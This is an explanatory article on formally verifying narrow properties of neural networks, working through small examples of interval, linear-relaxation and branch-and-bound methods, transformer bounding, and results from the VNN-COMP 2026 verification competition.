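# Certifying narrow behaviors of neural networks without understanding the whole model

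## What a guarantee about one behavior says

A neural network is a mathematical function trained on examples to do a task, such as recognizing objects in photographs, screening software for malware or writing text. The rules that lead from input to output come from training rather than from a programmer, and they take the form of numbers, from a few thousand to billions or more. This makes it hard to guarantee anything about what a network will do on an input nobody has tried.

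One way to get such a guarantee would be to understand the whole model, working out what each part computes and using that to predict the behavior. A more modest way is to state a single behavior exactly and look for evidence that it holds, leaving the rest of the network unexplained. When this works, it produces a certificate, which is a checkable result showing that a stated property holds, along with its conditions and any probability of error.

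### Networks and language models

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Some layers multiply their inputs by fixed numbers called weights and add other fixed numbers called biases. Simpler layers between these apply a nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The values the network computes along the way are called activations. A classifier is a network with one output per category, and its answer is the category with the largest output.

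Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, use an example small enough to write out in full. It has two inputs, u and v, two ReLU units, h and k, and two outputs, A and B:

h = max(0, u + v) and k = max(0, u − v)

A = h + k + 0.5 and B = 2h − k − 1

For the input (0.2, 0.3), h is 0.5 and k is 0, because u − v is negative. A is 1 and B is 0, so the answer is A.

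A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with layers in which the values at one token can depend on the values at other tokens.

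### The form of the claim

A guarantee about a behavior has a standard form: *for every input x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P*. Here f is the network with its weights fixed, and X is the set of inputs the guarantee covers, which may be infinite. P is a condition on the output, precise enough that a program can check it for any one input. X and P together form the specification. A single counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output violates P, refutes the guarantee.

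P always specifies only part of what we want from a network. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize cats correctly, which is why people train a network to do it. But they can define separate properties that a good recognizer should have.

In practice, a specification often describes what a counterexample to the property would look like. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each problem in the field's annual contest consists of a network, a specification of this kind and a time limit. A tool proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists.

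A guarantee about the small network can be proved without a tool. The network's answer at (0.3, 0.4) is A. If each coordinate can move by up to 0.3, u runs from 0 to 0.6 and v from 0.1 to 0.7. X is this square, and P is the condition that A exceeds B. A line of arithmetic proves that P holds at all of the infinitely many points in X. A − B equals 1.5 − h + 2k, and within the square h is at most 1.3 and k is at least 0, so the difference is at least 0.2. The proof doesn't require running the network or knowing what h and k represent.

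### Two examples, one easy to write down

Researchers have studied invariance under small input changes more than any other property. For example, a classifier may correctly label an image of a handwritten seven, and we may want the label to stay the same when the brightness of each pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. X is then the set of all images within that range, called the perturbation set, and P is the condition that the label stays "seven". These two choices fully specify the property, without a definition of what a seven is. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that a one-line formula of this kind grew to a couple of thousand lines in the file format that most tools then used, because the format had no short way to refer to all pixels at once.

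*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that ε is usually below 0.2 in the contest problems, while the closest two images with the same label are more than 0.5 apart. A proof of invariance around one image of a seven therefore covers infinitely many images, but most likely none of the other sevens in the collection.

A guarantee of refusal in one domain has the same form: for every prompt x that asks for help with making chemical weapons, the reply f(x) is a refusal. But neither the condition on x nor the condition on f(x) can be translated into mathematics. Developers define such a domain in ordinary language. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, uses a list of topics that includes synthesis, storage and ways around export controls.

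Lists like this leave many cases open. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had one language model label the same conversations using several definitions of "non-violent crime". Depending on which two definitions were compared, the labels differed on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. Longer definitions help up to a point (the paper's definition of harassment is over 300 lines long). But three people using the full definition of non-violent crime still failed to agree unanimously at a rate of 301 per 1,000, compared with 84 per 1,000 for three language models using the same document.

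"Is a refusal" is also hard to define, because a reply may be harmless by accident. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models, of which only 40 percent were genuine refusals. In about half, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer, and with a better command of the language it might have complied in some of those cases. A proof about refusal therefore has to replace X or P with a stand-in, such as a finite list of forbidden replies or the verdict of another model, and the guarantee applies only to that stand-in.

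### How strong the claim is

Suppose training had left the small network with a bias of 0.2 in A instead of 0.5. The answer at (0.3, 0.4) would still be A, by a comfortable margin, but near the corner (0.6, 0.7) the answer would become B in a triangle that covers 1/72 of the square. The claim that the answer is A for every input in the square would then be false. A point drawn uniformly at random from the square would still get the answer A with a probability above 98 percent, and someone who tried ten such points would find no error about 87 percent of the time.

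The word "safe" can refer to any of three claims of different strength. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in X, including any that an attacker might pick. A probabilistic guarantee holds for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and a test result covers only the inputs tested. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that, with a probabilistic guarantee, the distribution may not match what happens in use and rare failures can go undetected. Likewise, a positive verdict from *ProCerDCL* (2026), a method for checking that a compiler has left a network's behavior intact, allows rare violations and does not imply worst-case robustness. These limits matter a great deal for refusal, because people who want a forbidden answer do not choose their prompts at random.

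More testing does not provide a guarantee, because there are too many possible inputs to check. The standard images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each. If each pixel can take only 5 values, there are 5^784 possible images, or about 10^548. A machine checking a billion billion images every second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10^36.

### What the claim is about

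The f in a specification can be a larger system that contains the network, and for language models it often is. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) pair a general language model with a second model trained only on text about the permitted topic. The general model drafts a reply, and the system releases it only if the second model's probability for that reply is not too far below the general model's. After a set number of rejected drafts, the system abstains. This limits the probability of any given off-topic reply, whatever the prompt, but the limit doesn't apply if someone queries the general model directly.

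At the other end, f can be a single component. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of the standard specification language that allows conditions on the values in a hidden layer, between input and output. A proof that those values stay within some range shows nothing about the final answer without a further argument connecting the two. Similarly, when a network is part of an ordinary program, a proof about the network shows nothing about the program without further argument. Cordeiro and colleagues split that case into three separate proofs: that the network has its property, that the property still holds after conversion between real-world quantities and the network's numbers, and that the whole program then behaves as it should.

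### Narrow behaviors and whole networks

A behavior can be narrow because X is small, as with the images around one seven, or because P is a single simple condition, even if X is vast. A well-known example of the second kind comes from ACAS Xu, a set of test networks for aircraft collision avoidance. One required property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers could write this down because the network's five inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Singh and colleagues observe that properties covering such a wide range of inputs are hard to formulate for images and text, where a single input value has no clear meaning on its own.

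Refusal is a narrow kind of output, but the range of inputs it involves is enormous, so a guarantee about it can depend on every weight. For any one input, much of a network may have no effect on the output. At (0.3, 0.4) in the original small network, k is 0, so the weights leading out of k have no effect. Changing the weight that carries k into A from 1 to −3 leaves both outputs at that point unchanged. But at (0.6, 0.1), in the same square, k is 0.5. With the changed weight, A is −0.3 and B is −0.1 there, and the answer flips. The guarantee over the square therefore depends on a weight that has no effect at the square's center. In a fully connected layer, where each unit receives every output of the layer before, the connections alone give no reason to ignore any weight. Someone can exploit this by planting a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

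Still, a proof can use every weight without explaining what any of them do, as the calculation for the small network did. Singh and colleagues see this as a drawback as well as a convenience. A network may satisfy a safety property for reasons unrelated to any feature a person would find relevant, and they would hesitate to trust such a network. That concern is reasonable for behavior outside X, but a valid proof guarantees the property inside X however the network satisfies it.

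### Sound and complete methods

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and reports that the property holds, that it fails (with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown. A *sound* verifier never reports that a false property holds. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property in its class. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, but it is useless. Reporting "holds" after testing a thousand inputs is unsound, even though it is fast and often correct.

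For ReLU networks, deciding invariance is NP-complete, so the running time of every known complete method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Developers of practical tools therefore accept some "unknown" results, but they are much less willing to give up soundness. Every method in the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is sound, and only some are complete. In the 2026 contest, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150.

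No one can yet produce even incomplete proofs for the most capable AI systems. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) concludes that formal and quantitative methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how such systems behave, so researchers draw on several kinds of evidence. A proof over a fixed network covers every input in X. A certificate for a modified system covers the network together with added noise, a filter or a second model. Partial knowledge of the mechanism behind a behavior can make a proof shorter. Statistical and calculated methods estimate how often a rare failure occurs, using either samples of the model's behavior or its weights. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, detect internal signs of one behavior while the model runs. A complete inventory of a model's features, the units of meaning inside it, would support a claim that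 some dangerous behavior is absent.

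## How a verifier proves a property of a fixed network

A verifier searches for a counterexample to the property P. It takes the network's equations, the limits on the input and the negation of P, and either finds values that satisfy all of them at once or proves that no such values exist.

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof. It is a short list of numbers, and running the network on it once shows whether it violates the property. A proof has to rule out violations for infinitely many inputs, and it may consist of hundreds of thousands of separate cases. So when two tools in the annual contest disagree, the one that reports a violation has to demonstrate it. Ladner and colleagues describe how the organizers rerun the network on that tool's counterexample in a fixed software environment and check the result against the original property.

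### One small network, bounded three ways

The main techniques all fit on a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

This is the small network from the previous section with its inputs renamed, only output A kept, and that output's bias dropped. As before, h and k are the values of the two ReLU units. The question is how large y can get.

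*Interval arithmetic* tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h and k each lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but loose. h and k cannot both be 2, since h = 2 requires x2 = 1 and k = 2 requires x2 = −1. The intervals do not record that both units depend on the same x2.

A *linear relaxation* keeps that record. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 2)/2, which joins its endpoints. Therefore h ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and k ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x2 and gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

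*Splitting* removes the remaining error. Each unit is either on (its input is zero or more) or off (its input is negative). That gives four cases, and in each of them y is a plain linear expression:

- Both on: y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- Only h on: y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- Only k on: y = x1 − x2, which is at most 2.
- Both off: y = 0.

So y never exceeds 2, and the input (1, 0) shows that it can equal 2. The three methods settle different properties:

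| Method | Bound on y | y ≤ 3 | y ≤ 2.5 | y < 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | proved | unknown | unknown |
| Splitting both units | 2 | proved | proved | false, e.g. at (1, 0) |

All three methods are sound, but only the last is complete. Practical verifiers combine them, using bounds that take little compute where those suffice and splitting where they don't.

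### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula involving arithmetic has a solution. One can verify a ReLU network with an SMT solver by writing each unit as an either-or statement, but the solver may then have to go through every combination of on and off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off most of these choices by extending the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs directly.

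Reluplex represents each unit by two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and lets them disagree for a while. It starts from an assignment that breaks some constraints and repairs them one at a time. Suppose we want to know whether y < 1.5 in the small network, so the solver looks for a point where y is at least 1.5. It might proceed as follows:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output y is too small, so the solver raises h to 1.5.
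2. Now h no longer matches its own input, x1 + x2, which is still 0. The solver sets x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.5.
3. The input to the other unit, x1 − x2, has become 0.5 while k is still 0. The solver sets k to 0.5, and y becomes 2.

Every constraint now holds, and (1, 0.5) is a counterexample. The solver found it without splitting any unit into cases. It splits only the units it has to repair repeatedly, and in the paper's experiments the threshold was five repairs. It also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs, which often shows that a unit is always on or always off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 percent of the units settled all the others. When a case leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which earlier split caused it and can undo several splits at once.

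Reluplex performed much better than general-purpose tools. Katz and colleagues tested them on eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. A commercial optimizer solved the three that needed no splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

Another exact approach hands the problem to an optimizer. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) is the standard reference for its use on networks. Each unit that could be either on or off gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1. For a unit in the small network with input z, the constraints are

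h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the largest h they allow is (z + 2)/2, which is the line from the linear relaxation. An optimizer typically solves this relaxed version first and then fixes the switches one by one.

### Why the number of cases can explode

If n units could each be on or off, there are up to 2^n combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so it is likely that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in general.

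One half of that claim is easy: given a counterexample, running the network confirms it quickly. For the other half, they showed how to turn a well-known hard problem into a question about a network. The problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of n clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other". Each logical variable becomes an input that should be 0 or 1, and 1 − x stands for "not x". A clause with parts q1, q2 and q3 becomes

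1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The network adds up the clause values, and the sum can equal n only if the formula has a solution. A fast verifier would therefore also be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and nobody has found one in half a century of trying.

The inputs still have to be exactly 0 or 1, but the specification can only restrict them to a range. The paper's expression for this step is wrong because it also accepts an input of 0.5. Adding one unit per variable fixes the proof by letting the network compute x − max(0, 2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, this quantity is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so the specification can require it to be zero.

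The theorem also implies that if every true property of a ReLU network had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and co-NP would be the same class of problems. Most theorists believe they are different.

But this result is about the worst case and uses networks that encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't establish how hard a particular trained network is to verify. Reluplex needed 52,080 splits in total, or about 1,240 per network, to prove that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in one kind of head-on approach. It ran out of time on a single network of the same size when checking a property about strong turns over a large range of inputs.

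Training affects how hard a network is to verify, as does size. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, ran a mixed-integer solver on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. For a network trained to make its own bounds tight, the solver settled every test image within the one-hour limit and found that 14.45 percent were misclassified or could be made so. For a network of the same shape trained only on examples of attacks, the solver left so many images undecided that it could only place this share between 16.25 and 34.37 percent.

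### Carrying linear bounds through the layers

Most current verifiers spend their time on linear bounds, because these are fast and suit graphics processors. The best-known method is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It works backward from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
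2. Replace each unit with a straight line. For an upper bound on the output, use a line above the unit if its weight is positive and a line below it if its weight is negative.
3. Collect the terms. The result is a linear function of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then find the largest value of that linear function over X.

The last step needs no search when X is a box, because CROWN can set each input to whichever end of its range makes the function larger. The lines depend on the range of each unit's input, so CROWN first runs the same procedure for every hidden unit, as if that unit were an output. Zhang and colleagues could still bound a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for curved functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the lines.

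Much of the benefit comes from expressing everything in terms of the original inputs, so that terms like x2 in the small network can cancel. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, instead used intervals for some of the hidden units' ranges. This barely changed the final bounds for one digit classifier, but moved them by up to 5.6 for a deeper one and by up to 792 for the deepest. All the bounds remained sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything.

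For a ReLU that can be on or off, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the unit's output. In the small network, α = 1 gives the lower bound y ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2, α = 1/2 gives y ≥ x1 ≥ −1, and α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact.

An older family of methods doesn't allow this choice. Verifiers such as DeepZ track the set of possible values as a zonotope, a shape described by a center and a list of directions along which a point can move, each by a limited amount. This in effect gives the lines above and below a ReLU the same slope. In the small network that slope is 1/2, so the lower bound on y is −1. CROWN instead sets the lower slope separately for each unit by a simple rule. A later version, α-CROWN, improves all the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping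 early makes the bound looser but still valid.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines these bounds with splitting. Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5. The linear bound of 3 is too loose to prove it, so the verifier splits h into two cases, off and on. If h is off, y equals k, which is at most (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2, so the property holds. If h is on, the bound is 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which still reaches 3. The verifier therefore splits k in this case only, and both resulting cases have a bound of 2. This proves the property with three cases instead of four. In a network with hundreds of units, closing a case early can avoid an enormous number of others.

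A split also adds information that plain CROWN cannot use. If both units are off, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at most zero, so x1 cannot be positive. But CROWN still takes its final maximum over the whole square, where x1 can be 1. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding a multiple of each split condition to the quantity being bounded. In this example, they would replace x1 with

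x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

where β1 and β2 are any numbers that are zero or more. Whenever both units are off, the added terms are zero or positive, so an upper bound on the new expression is also an upper bound on x1. With β1 = β2 = 1/2 everything cancels, and the bound is 0. Gradient ascent finds good values for these multipliers, just as it does for the slopes. The same device reveals cases that are impossible, where no input satisfies all the splits at once. Plain CROWN can miss these, which is why combining it with splitting does not by itself give a complete verifier. Wang and colleagues proved that their method is both sound and complete.

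Before β-CROWN, complete verifiers often ran a linear programming solver on each case, which gives good bounds but is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor. β-CROWN can bound thousands of cases in parallel on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 properties of a small image classifier. A basic verifier of the older kind examined about 1,020 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36 percent. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases per property, took 118 seconds on average and timed out on 3 percent.

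The order of splitting also affects the running time. The 118-second result came from a rule that tries out a few promising units and splits the one that improves the bound most. With a rule that takes less computation per split and only estimates the improvement, the same verifier needed about 510,000 cases and 226 seconds.

The tool α,β-CROWN now combines these techniques. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version uses linear bounds with optimized slopes, branch and bound with split constraints, extra constraints called cutting planes, and mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

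### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that there is a limit to how far better lines can replace splitting. The graph of a ReLU between −2 and 2 is a bent line, and the smallest convex shape that contains it is a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). No convex description of one unit in terms of its own input can be tighter. They called the best bound obtainable from such descriptions the convex relaxation barrier, and proved that a family of methods, including CROWN, zonotopes and several that had looked different, can't produce a tighter bound.

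In the small network the barrier is at 3. The triangles allow x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and h = k = 1.5, although both units actually equal 1 at that input. No choice of slopes can rule out this point, so no method in the family can prove y ≤ 2.5.

Salman and colleagues computed the best possible bound of this kind for a range of image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For one digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, an exact solver had shown that the share of vulnerable or misclassified images was between 4.18 and 5.78 percent. A fast method in the family could show only that the share was at most 13.40 percent, and the best possible bound was 10.04 percent. Most of the looseness therefore came from the triangles, and optimizing the lines could not remove it. The gap was much smaller for networks trained with such bounds in mind.

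Branching is one of several ways past the barrier, because each split replaces the triangle with one of the ReLU's two exact pieces. Another is to describe a unit using all its inputs, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does for ReLUs. In the small network, x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative, so ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact answer, without any splitting.

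A verifier can also bound several units together. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains a method that finds constraints on the joint values of small groups of ReLUs. For the two units here, one such constraint is h + k ≤ x1 + 1, which is tighter than the bound of x1 + 2 from the separate lines. On one network, this method certified 506 regions, compared with 316 for a verifier that relaxes each unit separately.

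A cutting plane is a constraint of this type that a verifier adds to an already relaxed problem. The result stays sound as long as every added constraint is true of the real network, and a constraint helps if it excludes points like h = k = 1.5. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver and builds them into the linear bounds for each case. A newer technique, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from the cases a verifier has already worked through.

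Branching has done especially well among these options. Wang and colleagues tested a small convolutional digit classifier on 1,000 images. Linear bounds alone proved invariance for 15.8 percent of them, and the best multi-unit relaxation for 59.8 percent. With branching, the figure was 72.7 percent. No method could have exceeded 73.2 percent, because an attack had found counterexamples for many of the images left unproved.

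*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-unit relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks. Making them complete requires dividing the input region into pieces or adding specially designed units to the network.

### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

Transformers are harder to bound because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the input. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from every token, each of which is a list of numbers. The head multiplies a token's query with the key of each token that the first token can attend to, which gives one score per key. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for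 the first token is the average of the values, weighted this way.

Bounding each step separately loses the connections between steps. For example, an attention head with two tokens whose values are both 1 always outputs 1, because its weights sum to 1. But if both scores range from −1 to 1, each weight can range from about 0.12 to 0.88, and bounding the weights separately would allow any output from about 0.24 to 1.76.

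Layer normalization causes similar trouble. It subtracts the average from each number in a list, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. For the list (t, −t), with t between 1 and 3, the division always gives (1, −1), ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately can prove only that the first number lies between 1/3 and 3. If the standard deviation might be close to zero, the bounds become enormous.

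The products of queries and keys are the main difficulty. If q and k are numbers between −1 and 1, the graph of q·k is a saddle, and a single plane that lies above it fits well on one side and badly on the other. The plane 1 + q − k is exact at q = −1, k = 1, but it gives 3 at q = 1, k = −1, where the true product is −1. The plane 1 − q + k is exact at the second point and gives 3 at the first. The smaller of the two is at least as tight as either plane everywhere, but it bends where the planes meet, and carrying every such choice through the network would make the number of planes grow exponentially.

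*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that this bend can be written as a ReLU. The smaller of two numbers a and b is a − ReLU(a − b), so the existing methods for relaxing ReLUs apply. Putting a line with slope α under this ReLU gives the bound (1 − α)a + αb, a blend of the two planes. With α = 1/2, the bound on q·k is 1 everywhere. One version of the paper's tool chooses between the planes by a rule, and a slower one searches for the best blend and stops once the proof succeeds. Both were tested on 1,400 verification tasks for models that classify text as positive or negative. The bounds were tighter for most tasks, though the tool took longer.

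*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that the product is computationally harder than the softmax. If the query is fixed and each key and value varies within a box or an ellipsoid, a computer can find the exact worst case for one head in polynomial time. If the query varies too and the tokens range over boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. Ataei's method adds variables that stand for the products and constrains them jointly, which preserves the link between a head's attention weights and the values it combines. The method's error shrinks roughly with the square of the perturbation's size.

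Ataei also explains why the usual verifiers give loose bounds. They add up the worst case of each operation, although these worst cases may not happen together, just as the intervals in the small network added the largest h to the largest k. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the new bounds were tighter than those of both CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

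That is a substantial improvement, but the tests covered one head at a time and changed its inputs after layer normalization. A proof about refusal would have to carry the bounds through every layer and every token of the reply. Splitting is also less effective here, because one split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each side, while an exponential or a product remains curved however finely a verifier divides its range.

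### What the proof costs

Like the hand calculation in the previous section, these methods do not require knowing what any unit represents. A verifier needs only the weights, the set X and the condition P.

Verification takes a lot of computation. Without information about which units matter for the behavior, a verifier has to bound all of them, and the number of cases can double with each unit that might be on or off. Memory often runs out first. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights occupy about 4 gigabytes, but computing the bounds for a batch of inputs took almost 27 gigabytes. They found that during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights. Each hidden unit's range is calculated separately, and giving each calculation its own slopes would require on the order of L²d² numbers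 for a network with L layers of d units. Wang and colleagues reduced this to L²d by sharing slopes within a layer, which makes the bounds somewhat looser.

Singh and colleagues describe ProFIt, a method for finding an explanation after the proof is complete. It breaks a proof of invariance into parts belonging to individual units, discards the parts the proof doesn't need, and shows which input features the remaining parts respond to. For networks with ordinary training, the proofs relied on features that make little sense to a person. Proofs for networks trained to be provable avoided these features, but they also missed some that do make sense. An explanation found before the proof could be more useful, because it might show which units the verifier can safely approximate coarsely.

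## Which properties have been proved, and for how large a network

The best-known proofs about trained networks concern the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. These have three advantages that few other networks combine: they are small, their inputs are physical quantities, and engineers can say what the networks should advise in many situations.

### The aircraft networks

The ACAS Xu test set consists of 45 networks. Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases). The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the advice is the option with the lowest score.

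Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One makes the rule about head-on encounters exact. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" when both aircraft are flying at high speed and the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly toward the aircraft being advised. Another requires the network to advise a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

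Each property covers a whole type of encounter, so a proof also applies to encounters that nobody has recorded or simulated. Such proofs are practical with only five inputs because a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units. Halving all five ranges gives 32 smaller boxes, which are easier to bound, whereas halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would give about 10^236 boxes.

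In the original experiments, some of these problems took days and some runs never finished. The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 problems, which covered four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues list running times under three seconds for PyRAT, one of the three tools, on each of the first 45 problems.

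Some other small controllers allow even broader claims. One set of 12 contest problems covers the entire range of possible states for control systems with two to six state variables, using networks with at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six properties and refuting six.

Even in these cases, the proofs cover only what someone thought to specify. An aircraft network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in an encounter that none of them describes.

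### The 2026 contest

The contest groups its problems into benchmarks, sets of related networks and properties. Participants voted to choose the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track, which contained 3,373 problems in total. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and 10 of the 13 tools used one with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. The organizers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and rescale them so the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

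α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, and it has won every year since 2021. In second place, with 2,279, was a newcomer called Vibecheck. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track. PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726) followed. These two had placed third and second a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, when seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks.

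α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties and refuted 1,182. It gave one wrong answer and left 208 problems unsettled. That is a success rate of 94 percent, but almost a third of the problems come from a single benchmark of very small networks, all of which it settled. Without that benchmark the rate is 91 percent. The table shows its results on nine of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
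|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 0.1–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers, 100 categories | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classifiers, 200 categories | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
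| Traffic sign classifiers | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, a large photo classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network's properties are to prove. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of these allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, and their designers had made them shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalization with something easier to bound. But when every pixel could change by up to 1/255, α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each.

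Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the contest was unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The contest checks counterexamples but not proofs, so it credited SobolBox, a tool that searches for violations by sampling, with 204 "proved" properties, even though the tool's developer describes those verdicts as unsound.

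Finding counterexamples is much easier than proving that there are none. The organizers included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs a standard attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. Splitting and the other refinements therefore help mainly with proving true properties.

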